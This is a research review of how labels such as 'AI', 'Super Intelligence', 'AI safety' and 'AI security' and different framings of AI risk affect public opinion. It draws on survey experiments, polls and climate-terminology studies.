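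NSF, which spends more than $700 million a year on research in this area, has carried out the order rather literally. On its *Super Intelligence* page, it now says it has invested in "super intelligence research since the early 1960s", although its grantees at the time would not have described their work that way. The page's link for finding "funding in SI" runs a search for "artificial intelligence". The budget on the page is for the same research as before, so in this case the new name has had no visible effect on funding.

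Officials have mostly complied with the order, but other agencies use both terms. NIST's web page *Super intelligence* (2017), which the agency updated the day after the order, still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its old title. Giella found that the State Department describes a supply-chain agreement as its flagship effort on Super Intelligence, then refers to "AI" four times on the same page. When the Energy Department announced awards for Super Intelligence in science, half of the 12 projects it listed from one of its offices had "AI" in their names.

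Applicants for federal money now have to decide which terms to use. The order says the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms, and on 8 October Trump posted that the White House regards anyone who uses them as "THE ENEMY". *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that the order does not bind private companies and contains no penalty, but advises companies to choose their words carefully in proposals to agencies and to keep the old term when citing an existing law or grant. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* predicts that the new term will spread to agencies' calls for proposals.

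Nobody has yet shown that an application lost funding because it used the term "AI". But lawyers now advise applicants about using it, which is some evidence that a name can change how people write proposals even if it never changes a funding decision. A technical title makes this easier for researchers. "Constrained reinforcement learning for email agents" contains neither term, so an official can describe it either way.

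Outside the federal government, the response has followed political lines, and within ten weeks a speaker's choice of "AI" or "SI" had become a fairly good clue to their attitude towards the president. Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government calls it. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, promised that Congress would keep the old name, except for models that are close to superintelligence in the usual sense. Elon Musk said that he would rename his company, SpaceXAI, to match the federal term, according to TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'*.

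This makes the order a poor natural experiment. If Americans become more favourable to the technology in 2027, the new name may have helped, but so may other events from the same day. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on controls and outside audits of advanced models. Anyone reassured by the audits would be reassured under either name. Comparing California with other states would not solve the problem, since Californians hear the president too.

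The accord also shows how little the vocabulary reveals about the work. It asks companies to monitor the alignment of their models during training and deployment and to make sure the models do not break into computer systems, which most readers of this literature would call AI safety.

### Where "safety" remains

Officials have removed "safety" from the names of institutes but still talk about safety when describing the institutes' work. DSIT describes the AI Security Institute as the world's leading government capability for "AI safety and security research". Narayan announced in October 2026 that the institute was testing new models to help keep people safe. Journalists use the word even more freely. The Associated Press put "U.S. Center for AI Safety" in its headline about CAISSI, presumably because few readers would have recognised the official name.

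The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, kept the word "safety" a year after the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. November's Paris Call for AI Safety and Security uses both words, so its signatories don't have to choose between them. These names suit documents that many governments have to accept, because a government that prefers one word can read the other as a synonym.

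Chinese uses the same word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. A translator can add a phrase to distinguish them, but "AI Safety Institute" and "AI Security Institute" are identical when translated literally. A Chinese official who followed British policy only in translation could have missed the renaming of February 2025, and would have had to learn from the description of the institute's work that it had stopped promising to study bias.

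## Experiments that vary a name or a short description

Britain replaced "safety" with "security" in its AI institute's name on the same day it narrowed the institute's remit, so nobody can tell what effect the new name had on its own. An experiment can measure the effect of a name by randomly assigning people to read versions of a text that differ only in the name.

In most of these experiments, each participant sees only one name and doesn't learn that there were others. Some researchers instead ask everyone to rate a list of names. This takes fewer people, because a participant who rates everything generously raises all the scores equally. But people compare the items on a list, so someone who would have liked "AI security" in a newspaper might rate it lower after seeing "AI safety" just above it.

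Random assignment doesn't show whether a name changes readers' answers because they dislike it or because it makes them picture a different thing. For example, a story about an automated manager could call it a "robot" or an "algorithm", but people who read "robot" may imagine a machine with a face.

### Names for the technology

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022), in *Look! It’s a Computer Program! It’s an Algorithm! It’s AI!*, made the most detailed comparison of names for the technology itself. They posted a first version of the paper in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. In one experiment, 397 people, mostly British, each saw one of ten terms with no description, so about 40 people saw each term. They rated it from 1 to 5 on statements such as whether it has intentions or has great capabilities. These are the averages for five of the terms:

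| Term | Familiar | Competent | Complex | Like a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 2.98 | 4.01 | 3.76 | 2.39 |
| Algorithm | 3.26 | 3.74 | 3.66 | 1.97 |
| Automated system | 3.46 | 3.71 | 3.19 | 1.82 |
| Computer program | 3.80 | 4.10 | 3.51 | 1.76 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 2.29 | 3.44 | 3.68 | 1.93 |

The team also measured how easily people could picture the thing and how controllable it seemed. All six properties varied with the term. The term explained 44% of the variation in familiarity, 36% in how easily people could picture the thing, 18% in competence, 14% each in controllability and likeness to a human, and 11% in complexity.

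Some of these results have little to do with naming. People can picture a computer more easily than an algorithm because a computer is a physical object. The results for competence and human likeness are more interesting, because a company could truthfully call the same hiring software AI, an algorithm or a computer program. Calling it "artificial intelligence" would make it sound more human than the other names would, though people on average disagreed that even "artificial intelligence" had anything like a mind.

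The same participants also judged whether the thing named by the term would do better or worse than a human at 13 tasks, including predicting the weather, reading X-rays and diagnosing mental illness. The term made no clear difference to these ratings. On a five-point scale, every other term scored within 0.14 points of "artificial intelligence", while the average ratings of the easiest and hardest tasks differed by 1.8 points. With so few people per term, the experiment could have missed a difference of a quarter of a point.

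Langer and colleagues suggest that the comparison with a human led people to treat every term as meaning "not a human". Alternatively, the task may have supplied information that people otherwise had to guess from the name. Someone who hears that a "statistical model" reads X-rays can think about that task instead of having to imagine what the model might be good for.

For the other experiment, 622 new participants read a short story about a worker called Chris. In one version, Chris works in a call centre, and his performance is evaluated from recordings of his calls. In the other, he works in a factory and is assigned a machine part to check. The stories attributed the decision to "artificial intelligence", an "algorithm", an "automated system", a "computer program", a "robot", a "sophisticated statistical model" or a human manager. Between 40 and 48 people read each combination of workplace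 and decision-maker.

In the call centre, people's trust in the evaluation averaged 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 7 when it was attributed to "artificial intelligence", 3.1 for "algorithm" and 3.7 for "sophisticated statistical model". Fairness ratings rose in the same order, from 3.0 to 3.7 and 4.1. The gap in trust between "artificial intelligence" and "sophisticated statistical model" is about one standard deviation, which is large for a change of a few words. Because the groups were small, the true gap could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.7 points. The advantages of "algorithm" over "artificial intelligence" are barely statistically significant.

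In the factory, the names made much less difference. Fairness ratings ranged only from 5.6 to 5.9 across the six terms, and trust ratings from 4.6 to 5.3. "Sophisticated statistical model", which did best in the call centre, had the lowest average on both. Langer and colleagues write that this term and "algorithm" improved ratings overall, but the supporting figures come from the call centre alone. Averaged over the two jobs, the advantage in trust over "artificial intelligence" falls to about 0.4 points for "sophisticated statistical model" and 0.2 for "algorithm".

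Langer and colleagues tentatively suggest that surprise explains the difference between the jobs. People don't expect a machine to judge how someone talks to customers, so they look for clues about whether it can, and the only clue they have is its name. They aren't surprised that a machine can schedule maintenance. The flattering adjective "sophisticated" in the winning phrase may also explain part of the result, since the experiment did not test "statistical model" alone.

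The job mattered more than any name. Moving "artificial intelligence" from the call centre to the factory raised its fairness rating by 2.6 points, while the best change of name in the call centre raised it by about one. In the call centre, people trusted the human manager more than the system by at least one point, whatever the system was called.

The name had no effect on a third measure, which combined seven questions about the procedure, such as whether it was free of bias and whether Chris could appeal. Langer and colleagues suspect effects on individual questions may have cancelled out in the average. But several of the questions were about features that were the same in every version. For example, a reader who trusts a statistical model more than an AI still has no reason to think Chris can appeal against it.

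The researchers also worry that the choice of name could distort research findings. Their factory story repeats one from a 2018 study by Min Kyung Lee, which found no clear difference in trust between an algorithm and a manager who assigned work. Langer and colleagues got the same result when they called the system a "computer program" or a "robot", but the other four terms produced clearly less trust than the manager did. They conclude that the choice of word could have decided whether their study confirmed Lee's. The warning is fair, but it overstates how much the names differed. Trust was 0.24 points lower for the robot than for the manager, and 0.44 points lower for the AI. Only the AI's gap was statistically significant, but the difference between the two gaps is small enough to be chance.

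### Larger samples and later evidence

An earlier American experiment with many more people found that the name had no effect on answers to a policy question. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe of GovAI, a research centre then based at Oxford, reported it in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). They asked 2,000 Americans how much they agreed that a technology, randomly called "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots", requires careful management. On a scale from −2 to 2, average agreement was 1.49 for "AI", 1.46 for "AI and robots" and 1.40 for "robots". If the name had no effect, differences at least this large would arise by chance about one time in seven.

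About 82% of Americans agreed with the statement that the technology should be carefully managed and 6% disagreed, which left little room for the name to make a difference. The name might have mattered more for a question that divided people more evenly, such as whether to spend public money on the technology.

The name mattered a lot in another experiment from the same survey. Zhang and Dafoe gave each person one of the terms "artificial intelligence", "automation", "machine learning" and "robotics", and asked which of ten products used it. The term clearly affected the answers for nine of the products, including Google Search, driverless cars and industrial robots. People who saw "automation" ticked about one more product on average than people who saw "artificial intelligence". So respondents had different ideas of what the terms covered. But in the policy experiment, which shared only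 "AI" and "robots" with this one, people wanted careful management of both.

Ragot and colleagues studied anxiety instead, in *Effect of wordings on public perception toward Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They collected words that 705 people associated with AI, then tested how those words affected anxiety in another 552 people. Participants viewed computers more positively than robots or "new technologies". This fits the results of Langer and colleagues, whose participants found "computer" the most familiar of the ten terms and the least like a human. But again, computers and robots are different objects, so a person may sensibly fear one more than the other.

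All of these results predate the release of ChatGPT, and there seems to be no replication from 2025 or 2026. The familiarity ratings are the most likely to be out of date. In 2021 people found "artificial intelligence" less familiar than "algorithm", which would be surprising now. The associations of "artificial intelligence" have probably changed as well. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 56% of likely American voters were more concerned than excited about the growth of AI, and 18% were more excited than concerned.

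A newer experiment, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), compares human-like with plain language about AI. Before and after reading a text, participants answer the same questions, including how far testing can remove a system's flaws or prevent hacking. Because the experiment varies the style of the text, it does not update the comparison of names.

### Descriptions of AI risk

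While the experiments above tested names for machines, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charities and funders, tested names for efforts to do good, including AI safety. In its proposal on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects, it complained that people had argued over these names mostly from speculation. Open Philanthropy later recommended $88,240 for the experiments, so at least one major funder of AI safety thought it was worth paying to learn how the public reacts to names.

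Rethink Priorities ran three pilot studies. In one, about 1,400 American adults read short descriptions of eight causes and said how much they liked or disliked a movement that promotes giving resources to each. For each cause, participants read either a moderate or a controversial description, assigned at random, so about 700 people rated each version. None of the descriptions named the cause.

The moderate description of AI risk was "Ensuring that advanced artificial intelligence is safe, through research and regulation". The controversial one was about preventing possible threats from advanced AI that "could threaten the extinction of humanity". Across the causes, people generally liked the controversial descriptions less than the moderate ones. The gap was large for the welfare of digital minds and of farmed animals, and there appeared to be none for climate change and pandemics, but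 Rethink Priorities doesn't put AI risk in either group.

Even a clear difference in responses to the two descriptions of AI risk would be hard to attribute to the mention of extinction. The moderate version states a positive aim and mentions research and regulation, while the controversial one mentions neither. Readers might prefer the moderate version because it describes what the movement would do. Rethink Priorities acknowledges this problem and wants larger studies to test whether people dislike references to extinction or something else, such as a radical tone.

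People liked the controversial description of pandemics, which mentioned disasters that "could threaten the destruction of humanity", as much as the moderate one. This suggests that people don't always dislike talk of extinction. Rethink Priorities suggests that the memory of Covid-19 made such language seem less alarmist. If so, recent news may also affect how extreme the same words sound when they are about AI.

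### Names with and without descriptions

In another pilot, Rethink Priorities separated the effect of a name from the effect of what it stands for. It randomly assigned about 2,100 American adults to three groups. In the first, 690 people rated names alone, such as "longtermism", "effective altruism" and "existential security". In the second, 696 rated descriptions without names, and in the third, 710 saw both. The nine items did not include "AI safety".

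People usually liked a bare name much less than its description. They seldom disliked the name, but more of them chose the neutral midpoint of the seven-point scale, probably because they didn't know what the name meant. For example, if half of the people who read "existential security" understand it and rate it 6, while the other half don't understand it and choose 4, the name averages 5. If a description then makes everyone understand it and choose 6, the average rises by a full point, even though nobody disliked the name.

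The exceptions support this explanation. "Effective giving", "high impact giving" and a deliberately vague item, "positive action", did about as well on their own as with a description. A reader can guess what these mean, or at least tell that they are meant to be good. "AI safety" is probably closer to this group than "AI alignment", since "safety" is an everyday word used in its everyday sense. Without a description, "alignment" might score lower simply because more people would have no opinion of it.

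"Longtermism", by contrast, did badly whether people saw the name, the description or both. People who read only the description must have disliked or doubted the idea itself, at least as Rethink Priorities worded it. The description stressed effects "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away", and a different one might have done better, but a new name alone would probably not have made longtermism popular.

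The ratings of the bare names are also relevant to the dispute over "existential safety". "Global catastrophic risk reduction" did nearly as well as "effective giving", while "existential security" did relatively poorly. This fits Critch's advice to talk about "large scale risk" with audiences who don't know the word "existential". The evidence is only indirect, because nobody in the pilot rated "existential safety", and "existential security" differs from "global catastrophic risk reduction" in more than one word.

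The groups in the pilot differed in more than whether they saw names or descriptions. Only the people who rated bare names were told to judge the terms alone and not to look anything up, which may have encouraged neutral answers. They also rated more items than people in the other groups, who saw five each. A cleaner comparison is possible within the group that saw both a name and a description. Rethink Priorities used the same description for "existential risk reduction" and "global catastrophic risk reduction", and randomly chose which name appeared above it. Any difference between those ratings would come from the name alone, among people who also know what it refers to.

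### "AI safety" among other causes

The name "AI safety" appeared only in the third pilot, in which about 1,200 British adults each rated several causes and movements from 1 to 7, seeing each name with a description. "AI safety" scored 6.00, "global catastrophic risk reduction" 5.95, "effective giving" 5.65 and "longtermism" 4.75, according to a researcher's comment on Rethink Priorities' post. Pandemic preparedness scored about the same as AI safety, while climate change action and effective altruism scored slightly lower.

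Longtermism's average of 4.75 is still above the neutral point, so people did not dislike it on the whole. To make the gaps easier to interpret, the researchers estimated how often a person would rate one item above another. About 78% of people would rate AI safety above longtermism, 61% would rate AI safety above effective giving, and 51% would rate AI safety above global catastrophic risk reduction, which is practically a tie.

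When asked which topic they would most like to learn about, respondents put global catastrophic risk reduction first, AI safety close behind and longtermism last. Pandemic preparedness ranked fairly low even though people liked it, possibly because they felt they had learned enough about pandemics from Covid-19.

These results are hard to reconcile with the fear that "AI safety" puts the public off. They do not show how people react to the name itself, because everyone who rated it also read a description. The researchers also note that people who rate several items implicitly compare them. Longtermism may have scored lower because people rated it alongside pandemic preparedness, whose benefits are more immediate. The researchers would show each person only one item to estimate how many people would take an interest in AI safety if they came across it alone.

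The pilot also measured liking in the abstract, so a person could give AI safety a 6 without being willing to pay taxes for it, join a movement or vote for a candidate who supports it. Rethink Priorities plans more realistic tests, in which people would see one of several adverts and could sign up for a mailing list.

### How well people predicted the results

Most arguments for one name over another depend on a guess about how other people will react to it. Rethink Priorities tested such guesses with six markets on Manifold, a website where users bet on future events or unknown facts. Users predicted which of two items had done better, and they were wrong in four of the six markets.

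They gave "effective giving" a 72% chance of beating "AI safety" with the British public, and "effective altruism" a 67% chance of beating "global catastrophic risk reduction". They also expected people to like effective giving more than pandemic preparedness, and to be more interested in learning about pandemic preparedness than about AI safety. All four predictions were wrong. They correctly predicted that Americans would prefer "global catastrophic risk reduction" to "existential security", and "existential risk reduction" to "longtermism".

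Six questions are too few to show that people can't predict such things. The markets never gave any answer a very high probability, and even if their probabilities had been exactly right and the questions independent, they would have done this badly about one time in eleven. The questions were not independent, since all four failures came from the same British survey and three of them involved "effective giving" or "AI safety". Rethink Priorities included only clear differences, so close results can't explain the errors.

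The failures are still relevant to the disputes over "AI safety" and "AI alignment". Krueger writes that one name made the field respectable, and a lecturer reports that outsiders find another clearer. Both may be right, because they have watched particular people react, but their confidence is weak evidence about audiences they haven't tested.

### Names for climate change

Researchers have tested names for climate change on much larger samples than they have names for AI. As in AI safety, the question is whether a more alarming name makes the public take a danger more seriously. In 2019 *The Guardian* announced that it would use terms such as "climate emergency" and "climate crisis", because its editor thought "climate change" sounded too passive and gentle.

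In *Should We Change the Term We Use for “Climate Change”?*, Bruine de Bruin, Kruke and Sinatra (2024) randomly assigned 5,137 Americans to one of five terms. About a thousand people read each term, more than 20 times as many as read any version of the story about Chris. The team asked participants how familiar, concerning and urgent they found their term, and whether they would support climate policies and eat less red meat.

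People found "climate change" and "global warming" the most familiar and most concerning, followed by "climate crisis" and "climate emergency". There was no evidence that "crisis" or "emergency" made the problem seem more urgent. The term had less influence on support for policies and willingness to eat less meat, though both were lowest for "climate justice".

According to USC Price School's *Just say "climate change"*, 88% of people knew the term "climate change" but only 33% knew "climate justice". Concern depended more on political party than on the choice between most of the names. "Climate change" concerned 91% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans, while "climate justice" concerned 71% and 23%. Democrats were therefore almost twice as likely to be concerned about "climate justice" as Republicans were about "climate change".

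Bruine de Bruin and colleagues recommend familiar terms because people who didn't know a term were generally less likely to express concern. This part of the argument is weaker than the experiment because the researchers assigned the terms at random but could not assign familiarity. Someone who takes no interest in the climate will both know fewer terms and worry less. "Climate justice" also differs in meaning from the other terms. It sounds like a political cause, so a person can be very worried about floods and not be "concerned about climate justice".

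Other experiments on the alarming terms came to similar conclusions. In *Upping the ante?* (2021), Feldman and Hart used "climate emergency", "climate crisis" or "climate change" in news stories presented as Twitter posts. According to the environmental magazine Grist, the terms did not affect readers' emotions, their support for climate policy or their belief that action could help. In *Climate change terminology does not influence willingness to take climate action* (2024), Goldwert and colleagues report two experiments with 6,132 people in total, one in 63 countries and a replication in the United States. The British Psychological Society's digest quotes their conclusion that subtle changes of terminology are "not an effective use of resources".

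Carvalho (2023) describes the literature's conclusions as often divergent and cites a 2011 American experiment in which more people believed in "climate change" than in "global warming". By 2024, people were about equally familiar with the two terms and about equally concerned by them. The studies asked different questions, so the 2011 effect may persist, but it could plausibly have faded as the public grew used to both names.

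These results may not carry over to AI. Bruine de Bruin told Grist that the word is probably not the key to motivating people, because many are already concerned about climate change. A name is unlikely to sway people who have held an opinion for years. Fewer people have a settled opinion of AI safety research, so its name could matter more, much as the name did in the call centre. But the climate experiments suggest that an unfamiliar name does worse than a fairly familiar one. If so, the public may respond better to "AI safety" than to "AI alignment", though not necessarily better than to "AI security", which is also made up of ordinary words.

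### "AI safety" against "AI security"

No published experiment appears to compare "AI safety" with "AI security" or "AI alignment" while keeping the description the same. Rethink Priorities compared AI safety with other causes and found that the British public likes it about as much as preventing pandemics. Those results can't show whether the British government gained or lost public support when it chose "security".

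A June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute comes closest to comparing the labels "safety" and "security". It asked 1,007 likely American voters about several policies, presenting some as safety and others as security. A formal safety review of advanced models before release had 65% support, and government tests focused on national security risks had 59%. These are different policies, so the six-point gap may not be an effect of the word "safety".

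The full wording rules that out. In AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), the item on national security ended by asking, "Do you support or oppose government safety testing on AI models?", so both items used the word "safety". They also described different policies and presented different arguments from critics, and the same people answered both. Another pair of items from the poll gives a different result, as 71% supported mandatory safety tests and 70% supported cybersecurity requirements. The regulatory guardrails that 78% preferred to no regulation combined "safety measures and security standards", so that result can't show a preference for either word.

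The poll suggests that a politician who switches from "safety" to "security" to win over Republicans may gain nothing and lose some Democrats, which an experiment could test. The AI Policy Institute observes that Republicans were more favourable than Democrats to the security items. But Republicans supported them no more than the comparable safety items, at 65% for security against 66% for safety in one pair and 71% against 72% in the other. Democrats' support was 8 points lower for the national security tests than for the safety review, and 7 points lower for cybersecurity requirements than for safety tests. The wording may have lowered Democrats' support, but the items also described different policies, which could explain the gap just as easily.

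An experiment would first need a description that fits both names. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that ranks clearer terminology ninth for cost-effectiveness, notes that "AI security" can mean either the protection of AI systems from cyberattacks or the effects of advanced AI on national security. "Alignment" can refer to one user's wishes or to the values of society. A description of defences against hackers would fit "security" but make "alignment" look like a mistake. The email agent would work better. Its leaks come from both its own errors and outsiders' instructions, so all three names are accurate.

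The experimenters could then borrow the three-way design from Rethink Priorities. Some participants would see only a name, others a name with the description, and a control group only the description. Each person would see one version and say how much public money the project should get. If "AI security" still gets more money than "AI safety" when the description is present, people are responding to something in the name besides what it suggests about the research, such as its political associations.

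Sample size limits how small a difference such a study could detect. The figures below roughly estimate the smallest difference between two wordings that each design would detect about 80% of the time. They are in standard deviations so that different scales can be compared.

| Experiment | People per wording | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Langer and colleagues, call centre | 40 to 48 | 0.6 |
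| Zhang and Dafoe, careful management | About 670 | 0.15 |
| Rethink Priorities, descriptions of AI risk | About 700 | 0.15 |
| Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, climate terms | About 1,030 | 0.12 |

A study that showed three names, each alone and with the description, and included the control group would have seven versions. With a thousand people per version, it would need 7,000 participants and could detect a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations between two names. To detect whether the description shrinks that difference by the same amount, the experimenters would need twice as many people in each version they compare, because the differences with and without the description each have their own random error.

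## Experiments that change the message about AI risk

Longer texts give readers more information than names do, so experiments with longer texts should find larger effects, and on some questions they do. But the researchers asked about different things. Someone can become more worried about AI without wanting new rules, or want new rules without wanting to pay for safety research or write to a politician.

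### Beliefs about AI and support for rules

In May 2024, researchers in the United States showed people mock news articles about AI, each just over 400 words long. One article said AI would bring more accurate diagnoses, lessons tailored to each pupil and safer public places. The other predicted the opposite on the same topics, warning for example that pupils might no longer learn to write. The researchers compared 829 readers of the positive article and 877 readers of the negative one with 1,330 people who saw only a one-sentence definition of AI. Georgia State University paid for the survey.

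Everyone then rated from 1 to 7 how AI would affect jobs, health care, public safety, education and the quality of people's lives. Readers of the positive article gave ratings 0.40 points higher than the control group's, and readers of the negative article gave ratings 0.80 points lower. The positive article also raised support for developing AI further by 0.24 points, and the negative one lowered it by 0.67. The effect on support for regulation was much smaller. Readers of the negative article rated federal regulation 0.21 points more important than the control group did, and the positive article made no clear difference.

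An earlier experiment used a single sentence and a picture instead of an article. Support for developing AI was 58% among people who saw no message, 59% among those who saw a hopeful sentence, and 55% among those warned that AI could disrupt lives and even end humanity. So a full article probably has more effect than a slogan, since it repeats its point about five or six different parts of life.

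A weakness in the article experiment may have inflated its effects. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but they could not screen the control group this way because it had no article to read. The remaining readers were therefore more patient than the control group, and patient people may also have different opinions of AI.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found a similar pattern on a narrower subject. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read about how AI can save energy, read about how much energy it uses, or read nothing. On a scale from −100 to 100, the positive text raised people's view of AI's effect on the environment by 20.5 points, and the negative text lowered it by 29.4. It made almost no difference whether the text was attributed to a scientist or a news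 outlet. Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council funded the work and had no obvious stake in the result.

Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies again moved much less. It averaged 42 in the control group, rose by 5.4 points after the negative text and fell by 4.2 after the positive one. Brodeur and his co-authors write in their summary that positive messages lowered support for regulation, but the evidence is thin. If the positive text had no effect, a fall at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold. Only the version attributed to a news outlet, which lowered support by 6.0 points, met that threshold.

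In both experiments, a negative text changed readers' beliefs about AI four or five times as much as it changed their support for regulation. One reason is that the belief questions nearly asked readers whether they accepted what they had just read. To want more regulation, readers also had to think that a government could do something useful about the problem.

Brodeur and his co-authors also asked about government subsidies for heating and cooling systems that use AI. The positive text, which was about saving energy in buildings, raised support for these subsidies by 15.4 points. The text changed opinion most on the policy closest to its subject, so an article about AI's dangers may have little effect on support for a policy it doesn't mention.

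### Whether warnings of extinction distract from present harms

None of those texts focused on human extinction, which critics see as distracting from present harms. In a 2023 editorial, the editors of *Nature* asked people to stop talking about a future doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* disputes that editorial.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the causal claims behind the complaint that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. In one version of the complaint, such talk makes AI sound powerful, which attracts investment and hype, and the hype crowds out concern about present harms. The paper counters that ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear, and that investment need not distract anyone, since companies worry about immediate harms that could damage their brands. It accepts that technology executives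 could distract from present harms by resisting regulation and offering to regulate themselves instead.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a simpler version of the claim, that people who read about extinction care less about harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans, with 1,500 from Britain. Some participants read five headlines with short opening texts about existential risks. Others read about immediate risks or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in subject but not in quality of writing.

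The existential headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised the rating of AI's capability to cause them by 0.18 points.

One result does look like distraction from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference was just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple tests. The larger third experiment did not replicate this. The estimate was a rise of 0.11 points, and the margin of error makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. The questions also differed, because participants in the second experiment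 each rated one randomly chosen harm of each kind, while those in the third rated all of them.

Neither researcher seems to have had a motive to defend warnings about existential risk. Both are political scientists at the University of Zurich, and Hoes referred to "sci-fi doom" when announcing the result on social media. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, objects to that phrase but welcomes the finding. It argues that people who worry about one danger from AI usually worry more about the others too, and that readers should generally assume claims of distraction are false.

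That claim goes beyond what the experiments show. Participants could rate every danger highly, because worrying about extinction didn't stop them from worrying about bias. But if a foundation with a fixed budget pays for one more project on extinction, it has less money for projects on biased hiring software, even if its staff care just as much about bias as before. A parliamentary committee's time is limited in the same way. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws this distinction in its review of the evidence. It accepts that the result counts against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

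### Human-like language, metaphors and content

Experiments can also change a text's style while keeping its content the same. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* tests the common worry that describing AI as if it were a person leads people to misjudge it. The team took published articles about language models and about recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films, and prepared two versions of each. In one version, for example, nobody fully understands how the models "think", while in the other, nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them.

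Participants read seven or eight pages and passed a comprehension test. Before and after reading, they answered questions on topics including who is responsible for harm, whether people might lose control of AI, and whether AI will replace workers. The final sample was 815 Americans, recruited between January and May 2026. The US National Science Foundation and South Korea's science ministry funded the project.

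The human-like wording made little or no difference. When the team combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no difference on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. This suggests that removing verbs such as "think" and "decide" from a single article will not change readers' opinions much, though a small effect could build up over years of reading such language.

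Content mattered more. Another 97 of the 815 participants read the team's "Doomsday packet" of extracts on catastrophic risks and other severe harms, including a comparison of AI with nuclear weapons. Afterwards they had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and were less confident that testing can make AI safe. The results on loss of human control were inconclusive, which is surprising for a text of this kind, though the group was small.

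The fall in confidence in safety testing may reflect a change in the questions rather than the effect of the reading. To avoid repetition, the team asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, and every participant got the two sets in the same order. If people tend to answer the second set more pessimistically, confidence would seem to fall whatever they had read. The 718 readers of the neutral articles answered the same two sets and could have served as a comparison, but the reported test used only the Doomsday group. The question about AI's overall effect on society was the same both times, so that result is more reliable.

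In an older set of experiments, the FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that advises campaigners on wording, tried to explain AI better rather than more neutrally. It tested 32 short messages on 7,867 US adults in three waves of 1,557, 2,931 and 3,379 people. Its report *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) dates the surveys to between July 2022 and March 2023, so they ended within about four months of ChatGPT's release. The messages explained how AI works and how it reproduces bias, and none mentioned extinction.

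Some of the messages improved understanding a little. Agreement that biased AI-generated content causes harm rose by less than 2% relative to the control group when a message compared AI to an echo of society's biases, and by 6.5% when the message also mentioned the control powerful people have over AI. The belief that AI doesn't need humans fell by 4% to 6% after people saw messages about those who choose the data, write the programs and check the results.

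With only about 225 people per message and several outcomes for each, a few of the 32 messages would probably appear to work by luck. The FrameWorks Institute also asked participants whether they supported policies such as limits on personal data and independent audits, but the graphs it published with its recommendations show only effects on understanding. The institute does not name a funder. It says it aims to help people who promote AI in the public interest, so it had a reason to look for messages that work, but no obvious reason to prefer the echo metaphor to any other.

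### Messages that people say would make them act

Campaigners usually want people to act as well as change their opinions. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages would do most to make them act, for example by signing a petition or writing to a local politician. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

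Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the participant picked the strongest and the weakest. Every message came up about three times per person. Because participants compared messages instead of rating them one at a time, they couldn't give everything a high score. Researchers can use thousands of these choices to rank the messages and estimate how much they differ in strength.

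Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall. Trippenbach and colleagues write in their summary that these did worst in every demographic group, but in their detailed results the existential risk messages ranked last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

They conclude that concrete, everyday dangers move people more than abstract or distant ones. The ranking fits this only partly. Inequality and mental health are everyday matters, and both did poorly, though one unpopular message accounted for much of the low score for mental health. Weapons of mass destruction did better than either. People may have been responding to how familiar and imaginable each danger was, since they have seen pictures of bombed cities but not of an AI takeover.

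Jobs ranked first, but this result is also less useful to campaigners than the ranking suggests. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their work but rarely saw the threat to it as a political issue. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

The authors come from the communications agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk. They do not name a funder. They want a public movement for AI regulation, and they say warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so in that sense the result went against their own experience. But they had already argued from psychology that such warnings would fail, because people avoid thinking about death and can't relate the danger to their own lives. They then wrote the messages that tested this. They admit they have no direct evidence of these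 psychological effects for AI.

Engagious, a research firm, tested combining the everyday and catastrophic dangers of AI in one story. In July and August 2026, it ran focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who used dials to record their reactions as they listened to a script. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) reports that the most successful script started with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then described a recent incident, followed by catastrophic risks, and ended with specific rules, including government testing and a way to switch AI off in a crisis.

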